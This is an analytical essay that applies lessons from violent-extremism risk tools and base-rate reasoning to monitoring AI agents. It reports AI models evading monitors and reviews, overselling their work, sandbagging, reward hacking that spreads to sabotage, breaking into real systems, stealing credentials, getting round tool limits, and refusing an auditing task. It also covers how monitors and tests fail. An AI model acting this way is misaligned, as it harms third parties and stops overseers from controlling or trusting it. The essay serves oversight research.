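The TRAP-18 is an SPJ tool, like most tools in this field. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles that led experts to prefer SPJ to actuarial scales. There was little research on the risk factors, and most of it described what attackers had in common without checking whether other people had the same traits. Attacks were too rare to test predictions on. Radicalisation can end in extreme opinions, membership of a group or murder, and the same signs might not predict all three. A points score is also only valid if risk rises as signs accumulate, which it might not.

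These are good reasons not to attach a probability to a score, but they aren't evidence that experts combine the signs well. Thin research on risk factors harms an SPJ list as much as a score, because someone has to choose the factors for both. Dawes's equal-weight sum doesn't need outcome data to set its weights. Judgement would be favoured if signs didn't accumulate, but the reviewers cite a 2016 study by Jensen and LaFree in which risk factors did add to one another in predicting extremist attacks on people.

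Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed tests of these tools for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social research. They found 20 studies of six tools published up to the end of 2021. Across the studies that related TRAP-18 ratings to outcomes, the pooled correlation was 0.62, with an uncertainty range of 0.35 to 0.77. If half the people in a sample were attackers and the scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.62 would mean an AUC of about 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for the violence tools.

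A result that good is suspicious for such rare events. All the studies behind it were *retrospective*, meaning the outcome was already known when the researchers rated the person. Nearly all the samples came from public sources such as news articles and biographies. After an attack, journalists interview the neighbours and find the angry posts, but nobody does this for a man with the same grievance who stayed at home. Some studies also used convenient outcomes, such as whether the authorities stopped an attack, which doesn't separate dangerous people from harmless ones. The results also varied a lot, and the reviewers estimated that 86% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

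When researchers did the rating, they usually agreed with each other, with scores of 0.76 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two studies measured agreement in the field, and in one of them it fell to between 0.47 and 0.80. No study tested any of the six tools *prospectively*, by rating people first and then waiting to see who became violent. The reviewers conclude that the tools are useful checklists but shouldn't be the only basis for an important security decision.

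To see why it matters to study people who didn't attack, suppose the police assess 10,000 people reported as extremists, ten of whom will carry out an attack.

| Sign | Attackers with the sign | Others with the sign | Share of people with the sign who attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grievance | 9 of 10 | 3,996 of 9,990 | 0.2% |
| Leakage of a plan | 8 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 3.8% |

Leaking a plan raises a person's risk of attacking almost fortyfold, whereas having a grievance only about doubles it, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A researcher who studied only the ten attackers might think a grievance was the better sign, because slightly more of them had a grievance than leaked a plan. Even among the people who leaked a plan, 96% would never attack.

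A company investigating an AI incident can easily make the same mistake as the researcher. Its engineers read back through the agent's records, find that the agent ignored a refusal two weeks earlier, and add ignored refusals to their list of precursors. They also need to count the agents that ignored a refusal and then did nothing worse.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison for the sign described earlier, a user's reaction, and found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem. A worsening mood is therefore about as informative as the grievance in the table. The problems were in the same conversations, so this is evidence about detecting problems rather than predicting the model's later behaviour.

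There are few recorded cases of serious misbehaviour against which to test whether warning signs predict it. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. These records therefore can't show which signs come before the most serious kind of incident.

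### From cheating in training to other misconduct

There is more evidence about which kinds of training make a model misbehave. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tasks. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of attempts, sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The same amount of cheating can therefore indicate very different levels of danger, depending on how the model came to cheat.

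Anthropic reported a related result in September 2026, from a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by breaking into an internal server, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and using a stolen token to read private data. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs (uncertainty range about 26% to 52%).

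Both experiments found that models that learned to cheat during training are more likely to do other bad things. Neither tests whether a given model is more likely to attack something the day after it cheats. Suppose model A cheats in 40% of its sessions and causes a serious incident in 1%, while model B cheats in 5% and causes an incident in 0.1%. The model that cheats more also causes more incidents. But in 10,000 sessions, model A might cause 40 incidents in the 4,000 where it cheated and 60 in the 6,000 where it didn't, which is 1% either way. In that case, once the company knows it is dealing with model A, it can't use cheating to tell which sessions are more likely to include an incident.

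A company should therefore respond differently to the two kinds of link. If frequent cheating indicates that a model is dangerous, the company should delay the release or fix the training, and sending individual sessions to reviewers won't help much. If cheating comes shortly before something worse in the same deployment, a reviewer should look at the session.

Even across models, a mild sign can fail to predict the severe behaviour it resembles. Anthropic's simulation was part of an investigation into four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. It then used leaked credentials to get into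 a security company's database. The model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

Anthropic then searched its training records for milder examples of such biased reasoning, in which a model recognised a rule, talked itself out of following it and broke it. The table compares how often these examples appeared late in training with how often the finished models misbehaved seriously in simulated tests.

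| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Runs with a severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out of a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the mild sign and the highest rates of both kinds of serious misbehaviour. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and they trained on different mixtures of tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sign is useless. But a developer who had ranked these models by the mild sign would have worried least about Mythos 5. The last two columns also give conflicting results for Opus 4.6, so this comparison has the same problem with multiple outcomes that the terrorism researchers had.

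A narrower sign appeared in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable, much as it did in the incident. But Anthropic looked for this after the incident, and found occasional examples in the training of its recent models generally, so the sign has the same problem as grievance. To test whether it predicts incidents, someone would have to define it in advance and compare its rate across models before anybody knew which of them would cause one.

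### Two readings of one sign

Some recent incidents fall between a minor oddity and a serious escalation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. The IANS article also says that OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026 in which its models acted in unintended ways.

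Anthropic says the actions in its October report had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. Most of the actions were examples of what it calls *persistence*, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). When Claude couldn't finish a task within its restrictions, it worked around them instead of stopping.

The agent may have used the link-shortening trick because it was excessively persistent and treated the limit on its tool as another technical problem to solve to finish the task. But it could also have been disposed to escape oversight, and bypassed the limit because it was a form of control. These explanations lead to different predictions. A persistent agent is most dangerous when something blocks its task, so clear limits and a way to give up should make it safer. An agent disposed to escape oversight would also evade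 controls that weren't in its way, and would have a reason to hide what it did.

Companies have reason to worry even if persistence is the better explanation. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in the four break-ins, yet the models stole credentials and, in one case, deleted records from a real company's system. Persistence can also lead to evasion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that worked around a security scanner and openly explained this. OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

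Several experiments on the September incidents help distinguish between the readings. In one, researchers replayed a session in which an internal research model at Anthropic had lost its assigned target and gone on to attack strangers' computers. This time they gave the model a command that let it end a broken task without penalty, and in every replay it gave up within four turns of losing the target. This suggests the model had been persisting with its task, since an agent looking for a chance to escape would have had less reason to quit.

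Another test is to replay an incident with clearer limits. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In replays from the original record, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a domain record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed it had permission without checking, which is reckless, but it obeyed the operator's prohibition.

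Varying whether the agent thinks it is being watched also helps. When asked whether its actions could do real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its ordinary answers and 27% of the answers it believed the operators wouldn't read. This is weak evidence that the model isn't merely persistent, because persistence alone gives it no obvious reason to be franker in private. But the difference is only in what the model said, and a better test would be whether it breaks more rules when it thinks nobody is watching.

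Concealment is even more informative when it doesn't help with the task. Anthropic gives altering records and hiding a code change as examples of misconduct that developers can look for in agents. An agent would seldom need to do either to finish a task. The coding agent's use of a borrowed credential fits both evasion and an attempt to finish the job, but its failure to mention the credential fits evasion slightly better. The company could ask the agent to list every credential it had used. If the list included the deployment script's credential, the agent had probably just left it out earlier for brevity. If the agent repeatedly left out that credential while listing the others, a reviewer should take the matter much more seriously.

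### Running the same moment again

A developer can roughly rerun a situation to see what a model would do, by restoring the record up to a chosen step and letting the model continue from there many times. Nobody can do this with a person, for example by returning a man to the day he bought a rifle.

Rerunning a task is informative even when each run starts from the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models that had internet access. It found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, out of its 43 runs, which leaves one in the 79 runs by other models. So the choice of model mattered a great deal, but Mythos 5 took no such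 action in most of its runs.

Its other 34 runs provide a comparison group, which terrorism researchers often lack. Suppose eight of the nine bad runs included an early attempt to open an email account. The attempt would be a useful sign if only four of the 34 acceptable runs also included one, but nearly worthless if 30 of them did.

Restarting a model from the middle of a session can show whether reassuring behaviour was typical. In one session, Anthropic's internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. Anthropic doesn't know whether the other runs would have stopped later. If each further block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half the runs would have stopped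 after about 120 actions. If the model's decisions within a run were strongly related, most runs might have continued indefinitely.

Anthropic designed these reruns to explain incidents that had already happened, but a developer could also use them to test whether a warning sign predicts escalation. For the coding agent, the sign might be using a credential issued for something else after a refusal, and the escalation might be switching off logging or copying data out of the company within the next 200 steps. The developer would write down both definitions first, then pick 100 recorded sessions with the sign and 100 in which the same version of the model met a similar refusal and stopped. It would restart each session 20 times in a sealed copy of the company's systems, with new work that the logging service obstructs. Graders who don't know which group a run belongs to would count the escalations.

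Suppose the developer finds 60 escalations in the 2,000 runs that followed the sign and 20 in the 2,000 that didn't. The sign would then triple the risk, from 1% to 3%. The developer should also check how many sessions the 60 escalations came from, because reruns of one session tend to end the same way. If three sessions produced 50 of them, the result would depend mostly on those three, and the developer would learn more from adding sessions than from rerunning the same ones.

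The developer could also edit the borrowed credential out of the record and rerun the sessions. This might change the results, because a model's own recent activity seems to make it more likely to continue what it is doing. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. If removing the credential made escalations rarer, ending a session after the sign might prevent some of them. If removing it made no difference, the sign would be a symptom of something in the model or its task, and a fresh session could be just as risky.

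Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a related use of prepared records. Researchers gave four Claude models safety research to do, sometimes from the start and sometimes from a record in which sabotage had already begun. None of the models started sabotage unprompted. Researchers can use prepared records to study what follows a warning sign that models rarely produce themselves, but not to measure how often the sign would arise.

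### What reruns can't settle

Reruns make rare events easier to study, but ruling out very low rates still takes many runs. If a developer sees no escalations in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. A rate that low would still matter to a company with a million sessions a month, because it would mean about 100 escalations a month.

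The model may also recognise the test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easy this is by showing a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and counting how often it mistook the test for real use. The rate would be 50% if the tests were indistinguishable from real use. It was 4.6% for ordinary automated tests for reward hacking and 32.8% for tests built with real instructions, tools and code.

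Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, tests with real materials almost never fooled the judge. Making the scenario more detailed and realistic raised the share that did to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. Some genuine conversations about harmful subjects also looked like tests. This is a serious problem for studying precursors, because any opportunity for serious misbehaviour is likely to look staged.

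It is hard to predict whether a model that recognises a test will behave better or worse. A model that wanted to seem safe would behave better. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated as the tests became more realistic, but cheating on a programming test is a minor offence. A model may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful also contained a statement that the environment, or the people in it, weren't real. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), UK AISI's researchers say they aren't yet sure how far an agent acting on the real internet believed it was in a fictional scenario.

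Restarting from a genuine session should reduce the problem, since everything the model has seen up to that point is real, but what follows is usually simulated. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model made up the responses of the websites and programs that the agent used, and a capable agent might notice. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results. It trusts comparisons between two conditions more than any single rate, so the finding that a sign triples the risk would deserve more confidence than the figure of 3%.

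A developer can partly check reruns against live sessions by using an outcome that happens often. Suppose reruns predict that 30% of agents that borrow a credential will get round another refusal within a week, compared with 10% of other agents. A few hundred live sessions of each kind would show whether this was roughly right, provided that the developer recorded the sign before knowing the outcome and treated both groups alike. If this prediction was wrong, the developer would have little reason to trust the reruns' predictions about agents switching off the logs.

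## What does rarity do to an alarm?

Even a warning sign that triples the risk of an escalation will usually not be followed by one if escalations are rare enough. Psychologists had the same problem with their tests in the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. This is hard to achieve when a condition is rare, because a psychologist who never diagnosed it would nearly always be right. Meehl and Rosen couldn't say whether most published tests met this standard, because researchers almost never reported the base rates.

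### A million sessions

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month, and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the serious sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 0.9%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

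PPV = *b s* / [*b s* + (1 − *b*) *f*]

The top is the share of all sessions that are both serious and flagged. The bottom is the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. Comparing serious with harmless sessions among the flags gives a version that is easier to use:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × *s*/*f*

For this monitor *s*/*f* is 90, so a flag makes the odds of serious misconduct 90 times higher, whatever the base rate. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 111. To make a flag more likely right than wrong, the company would need a false positive rate below 0.01%, even if the monitor caught every serious session. As a rough guide, the false positive rate can be no larger than the base rate.

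The monitor is very useful for deciding which sessions to read. Reading the flagged sessions at five minutes each would take about 840 hours and find 90 serious cases, while reading the same number at random would find about one. If the company let the monitor shut agents down automatically, however, it would stop 111 harmless agents for every dangerous one. By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the company should switch the monitor off altogether, because it gets 10,009 sessions wrong (9,999 false alarms and ten misses) and a monitor that never flagged anything would get only 100 wrong. But that standard treats a needless review and a missed escalation as equally bad, which hardly any company would.

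When serious cases are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false even if it catches 90% of those cases. People often assume that a flag from such a monitor is 90% likely to be right. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues make this mistake, confusing the chance of a sign given a diagnosis with the chance of the diagnosis given the sign. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons still neglect base rates to some degree. In one of its cases, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The scan detects 85% of such fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 25% of healthy wrists. A positive scan therefore raises the chance of a fracture to only about 15%.

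### Running a second check

The company could run a second check on the 10,089 flagged sessions. If this check has the same error rates as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently, it flags 81 of the 90 serious sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. PPV rises to about 45%, and a reviewer can read all 181 remaining sessions in about 15 hours. But the company now misses 19 of the 100 serious sessions instead of ten.

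Running both checks on all the traffic and referring every session that either one flags would catch 99 of the 100. But it would also produce nearly 20,000 false alarms, for a PPV of 0.5%.

The 45% depends on the second check wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless sessions that the first check wrongly flagged. That rate is hard to achieve because those sessions aren't typical harmless ones. Some may be security drills with planted credentials, and others may come from agents that had to switch off logging to repair it. Whatever triggered the first check may also trigger the second. The table shows how PPV changes if it does, assuming that the second check still catches 81 serious sessions.

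| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 45% |
| 5% | 500 | 14% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Two language models could easily make the same errors because they were trained on much of the same text, may have similar instructions, and process the same transcript. If the security team authorised a drill but the transcript doesn't mention it, neither model can take that into account.

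Two reviewers can also miss the same cases. Hall and Thompson report that METR, which used AI models to help investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face, warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. If an agent says it borrowed a credential because the refusal was obviously a misconfiguration, two reviewers with this tendency may both accept the excuse. Hall and Thompson have also begun to study whether a model is more lenient toward other models from its own developer.

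A second check should therefore help most when it uses different evidence. Asking the credential's owner whether the agent had permission probably helps more than asking another model to read the transcript. If a company uses two models, it can measure how much their false alarms overlap by giving both a few thousand known harmless sessions and counting how many of the first model's false alarms the second repeats.

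### The same tools at different base rates

Forensic tools have the same problem, although the events they predict are much more common. Researchers reviewed 102 studies of four widely used tools, covering 92,720 people. Most studies reported too little to calculate anything beyond the AUC, so Meehl and Rosen's complaint still applies 70 years later. From the 24 studies that reported enough, they estimated each tool's sensitivity and false positive rate. They then calculated its PPV at the lowest and highest reoffending rates they could find in recent statistics and studies.

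| Tool and what it predicts | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV at lowest base rate | PPV at highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R, any offence | 64% | 43% | 36% (base rate 27%) | 63% (53%) |
| ODARA, violence against a partner | 82% | 39% | 24% (13%) | 64% (46%) |
| VRAG, violence | 62% | 30% | 23% (13%) | 35% (21%) |
| Static-99R, sexual offence | 46% | 14% | 6% (2%) | 33% (13%) |

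PPV ranges from 6% to 64%, although the tools' median AUCs all lie between 0.68 and 0.71. The tools would look almost interchangeable if compared by AUC alone. The figures are approximate, partly because studies of the same tool used different cut-offs for "high risk". For the Static-99R at the 2% base rate, the uncertainty range for PPV is 3% to 13%.

That 2% is the share of people convicted of sexual abuse in German statistics who were convicted of the same kind of offence again within three years. The next table shows the results the Static-99R would give for 10,000 men from a similar population.

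| | New conviction | No new conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 93 | 1,352 | 1,445 |
| Low score | 107 | 8,448 | 8,555 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,445 men with a high score, 1,352 have no new conviction. A court that detained all of them to prevent 93 offences would detain about 15 men for each man it was right about. Of the men with a low score, 98.7% have no new conviction. This share is the tool's *negative predictive value*, the counterpart of PPV for cases the tool doesn't flag.

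The low score seems far more reliable than the high one, mostly because 98% of all the men have no new conviction. A low score agrees with what was already likely, while a high score goes against it. But the high score changes the estimate more, raising a man's risk from 2% to 6.4%, while a low score lowers it from 2% to about 1.3%. The low-scoring group also includes more than half of the men with a new conviction (107 of 200).

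When events are rare enough, even a useless monitor has an excellent negative predictive value. If the company in the earlier example flagged 1% of its million sessions at random, 99.99% of the unflagged sessions would be harmless, compared with 99.999% for the real monitor. Yet the random monitor would miss 99 serious sessions, while the real one misses ten. A developer's claim that nearly every session its monitor cleared was harmless is therefore very weak evidence that the monitor works. The number of serious sessions it missed is much more informative.

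Base rates also change over time. In the sample used to build the VRAG, 31% of the men reoffended violently, and at that rate its PPV is 48%. At 13%, the lowest recent rate, the PPV is 23%. The men in the original sample were Canadian prisoners and psychiatric patients, which explains some of the gap, but reoffending has also declined in recent decades. An AI monitor's PPV should likewise fall whenever training makes the model safer. If the company cuts the number of serious sessions from 100 to 50, the same monitor's PPV falls from 0.9% to about 0.45%, and its reviewers may think the monitor has got worse.

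### Why test results look better than real monitoring

Researchers who test AI monitors need enough misconduct to measure sensitivity, so their test sets contain far more of it than ordinary traffic does. For example, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of agent records, from 10,919 runs of 21 models on software and research tasks. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having models classify transcripts. People reviewed every example and also confirmed that 1,014 runs were harmless. METR warns that the share of runs with a misconduct label isn't a meaningful base rate, because it depends on where the researchers looked.

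METR found no natural cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove mentions of those instructions from Claude's reasoning. The best monitors reached AUCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80% to 90% of true cases at a 5% false positive rate. METR notes that the prompted examples are often obvious and that a real saboteur might be subtler.

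The auditor study described earlier, in which GPT-5 raised three false alarms for every two real catches of reward hacking, followed up on this work. Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, keeping METR's prompt so that the results would be comparable. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused the task.

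By Bayes' rule, the share of an auditor's flags that are correct depends on how common reward hacking is, so these results settle little about how far to trust a flag. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of harmless records. On MALT's 103 reward hacks and 1,014 confirmed harmless runs, about 66% of its flags would be correct. If 3% of records contained reward hacking, about 38% would be correct, close to the 40% that GPT-5 achieved. If one record in 10,000 contained it, only 0.2% would be correct, or about 500 false alarms for each reward hack caught.

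Testing a monitor for rare events also requires very accurate labels. MALT includes another 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without having people check them, and METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. That could be nearly 500 runs with unnoticed misconduct, more than all the natural examples in the collection. A perfect monitor would flag these runs and appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%. To show a false positive rate of 0.01%, a company needs people to check the flagged sessions that were labelled harmless, because many of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors.

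### How often coding agents misbehave in real use

To estimate what a flag means in practice, a company needs rates from ordinary sessions. The best available figures are probably in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

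The study counted two behaviours. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review or deleting a failing test. *Overselling* means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests pass when the agent never ran them.

Claude Opus 5 judged every transcript using a written procedure for each behaviour. For monitor evasion, it had to identify a check that applied to the work, find an act that weakened it, and rule out cases where the user had knowingly approved the bypass. For overselling, it had to compare the agent's claims with the output of its tools and decide whether the claims would mislead a reasonable user. A later correction did not cancel the finding. The method resembles the early steps of a structured assessment, although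 it was designed to detect conduct in the transcript rather than predict what would come next.

The judge also marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its work into the main code. It removed the requirement, merged the work and then put the requirement back. In a case that wasn't severe, an agent skipped some automatic checks on a side branch, where a person still had to approve the work.

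| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in one set of sessions as in the other, so a company can't assume either rate applies to its own sessions. The rate probably depends on the users, tasks and instructions. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because this user's instructions contained rules about code review. An agent can evade a review only if one is required, so a careful user with many rules may record more violations than a careless user with none.

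The judge's errors affect these rates too. If a judge has sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the share of sessions it flags is

*r* = *b s* + (1 − *b*) *f*, so *b* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The flagged rate of 14.7% for monitor evasion then implies a true rate of 15.4%, a small correction. But the flagged rate of 1.9% for severe evasion implies a true rate of only 1.0%. If the judge instead wrongly flagged 1.9% of sessions, there might be no severe cases.

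To guard against this, Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different developer, make the best case against each severe finding and then decide whether to overturn it. The check wasn't fully independent, since the second model also considered the first one's judgement. More reassuringly, the judge found almost no severe evasion in 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, so its false positive rate there can't be much above 0.1%. The rate could be higher in SWE-chat, where more sessions may contain rules for the judge to misread, but most of the severe cases are probably real. The judge may also have missed some severe cases, because it had to treat anything the transcript didn't prove as not severe.

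Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is, even though they aren't reliable enough to catch every case. That seems right for something like overselling, but not for very rare events. The monitor in the million-session example flags 10,089 sessions if 100 of them are serious, and 10,000 if none are. The company could use the number of flags to distinguish these situations only if it knew the false positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. Somebody has to read the flagged sessions to find out whether any are serious.

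### From minor misconduct to escalation

The rate of minor misconduct is easier to measure than the rate of escalation, but it can't reliably be used to estimate it because the ratio between the two varies. In SWE-chat, about one in eight cases of monitor evasion was severe, compared with about one in 19 cases of overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the figure for overselling was closer to one in 57, though it is based on very few severe cases.

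Even the severe cases aren't necessarily escalations. In one, an agent invented a record of decisions the user had never made and saved it with the project. The user noticed and had the change reversed. The fabrication was flagrant but did little damage, and the study didn't follow the deployment to see whether the agent later did anything worse. The study also leaves out many other warning signs. For example, the agent that borrowed a credential to repair the data job might count under neither heading, because the database's refusal wasn't a check on the agent's work and the agent described the repair accurately.

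Minor misconduct does set a limit on how well it can predict an escalation. If a share *m* of sessions contain the sign and a share *e* lead to an escalation, then

PPV of the sign ≤ *e*/*m*

Equality holds only if every escalation follows a session with the sign. Suppose 14.7% of a million sessions contain monitor evasion and 100 sessions lead to an escalation. Even if all 100 contained monitor evasion, its PPV would be only about 0.07%, because the other 146,900 sessions with monitor evasion did not lead to an escalation.

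The rates of monitor evasion and escalation can also change independently. If the developer trains its agents to stop skipping automatic checks, monitor evasion might fall from 14.7% to 5% without preventing any of the 100 escalations. A new model could also skip fewer checks but be more dangerous, much as Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild biased reasoning but behaved worst.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the rate of escalations. OpenAI's monitor raised no alert at its highest level in tens of millions of coding sessions. If there were 20 million sessions, and the monitor would have recognised any incident that serious, the true rate is probably below about one in six million. At one in six million, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 67,000 false alarms for every escalation it caught.

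## How is an alarm threshold set and kept calibrated?

When serious sessions are this rare, any useful monitor raises false alarms, and the company has to decide how many to accept. Suppose a session has a probability *p* of being a true case. If the company refers it, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the review is needless, which costs C_F. If the company lets it pass, there is a chance *p* of a miss, which costs C_M. Referring is cheaper on average when

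(1 − *p*) C_F < *p* C_M

which is the same as

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The coding agent's session had a 3% chance of being followed by a serious incident. By this rule, the company should refer the session if a miss costs more than about 32 times as much as a needless review. If a review takes $10 of an engineer's time, the company should refer the session if a missed incident would cost more than about $320.

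The threshold depends on what the company does after a flag. Suppose wrongly shutting the agent down would waste $2,000 of work and an incident would cost $50,000. The threshold for a shutdown is then a 2,000/52,000, or 3.8%, probability of an incident. If the probability is 3%, the company should read the log but leave the agent running.

C_M should include only the harm that a referral could still prevent. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), a paper about checking language models' answers, argues that the order of review should depend on how likely an error is, its impact, the cost of checking and whether anyone can act on the result. In its benchmark, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as ranking by all these factors on one of the two measures and worse on the other.

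Google DeepMind set the threshold of its probe against misuse by weighting three error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, these weights treat one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm on an ordinary request. This is because the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack changes its rate much more than a single false alarm does.

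The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, but the probes missed too many attacks. Raising the weight to 5 cut their chosen probe's miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%, but increased its false positive rate on ordinary requests from 0.2% to 0.7%, or about 5,000 more false alarms per million requests.

### Starting from the reviewers' time

The harm from a missed escalation is hard to quantify, so many developers set the threshold by starting from the number of cases their reviewers can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 records of AI agents, many of which contained an attempt to misuse the agent. It allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless records and measured how much misuse the monitor caught within that limit. Earlier research on controlling untrusted AI models had allowed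 reviewers to check 2% of all records.

A company with a million sessions a month and time for 10,000 reviews would refer the 1% with the highest scores. This requires only a good ranking, whereas the cost rule requires accurate probabilities. But the review budget still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a needless review. If the lowest-scoring session reviewed has a 0.05% chance of being a true case, the company is acting as if a miss is about 2,000 times as bad as a needless review. If its managers think a miss is 20,000 times as bad, they should hire more reviewers.

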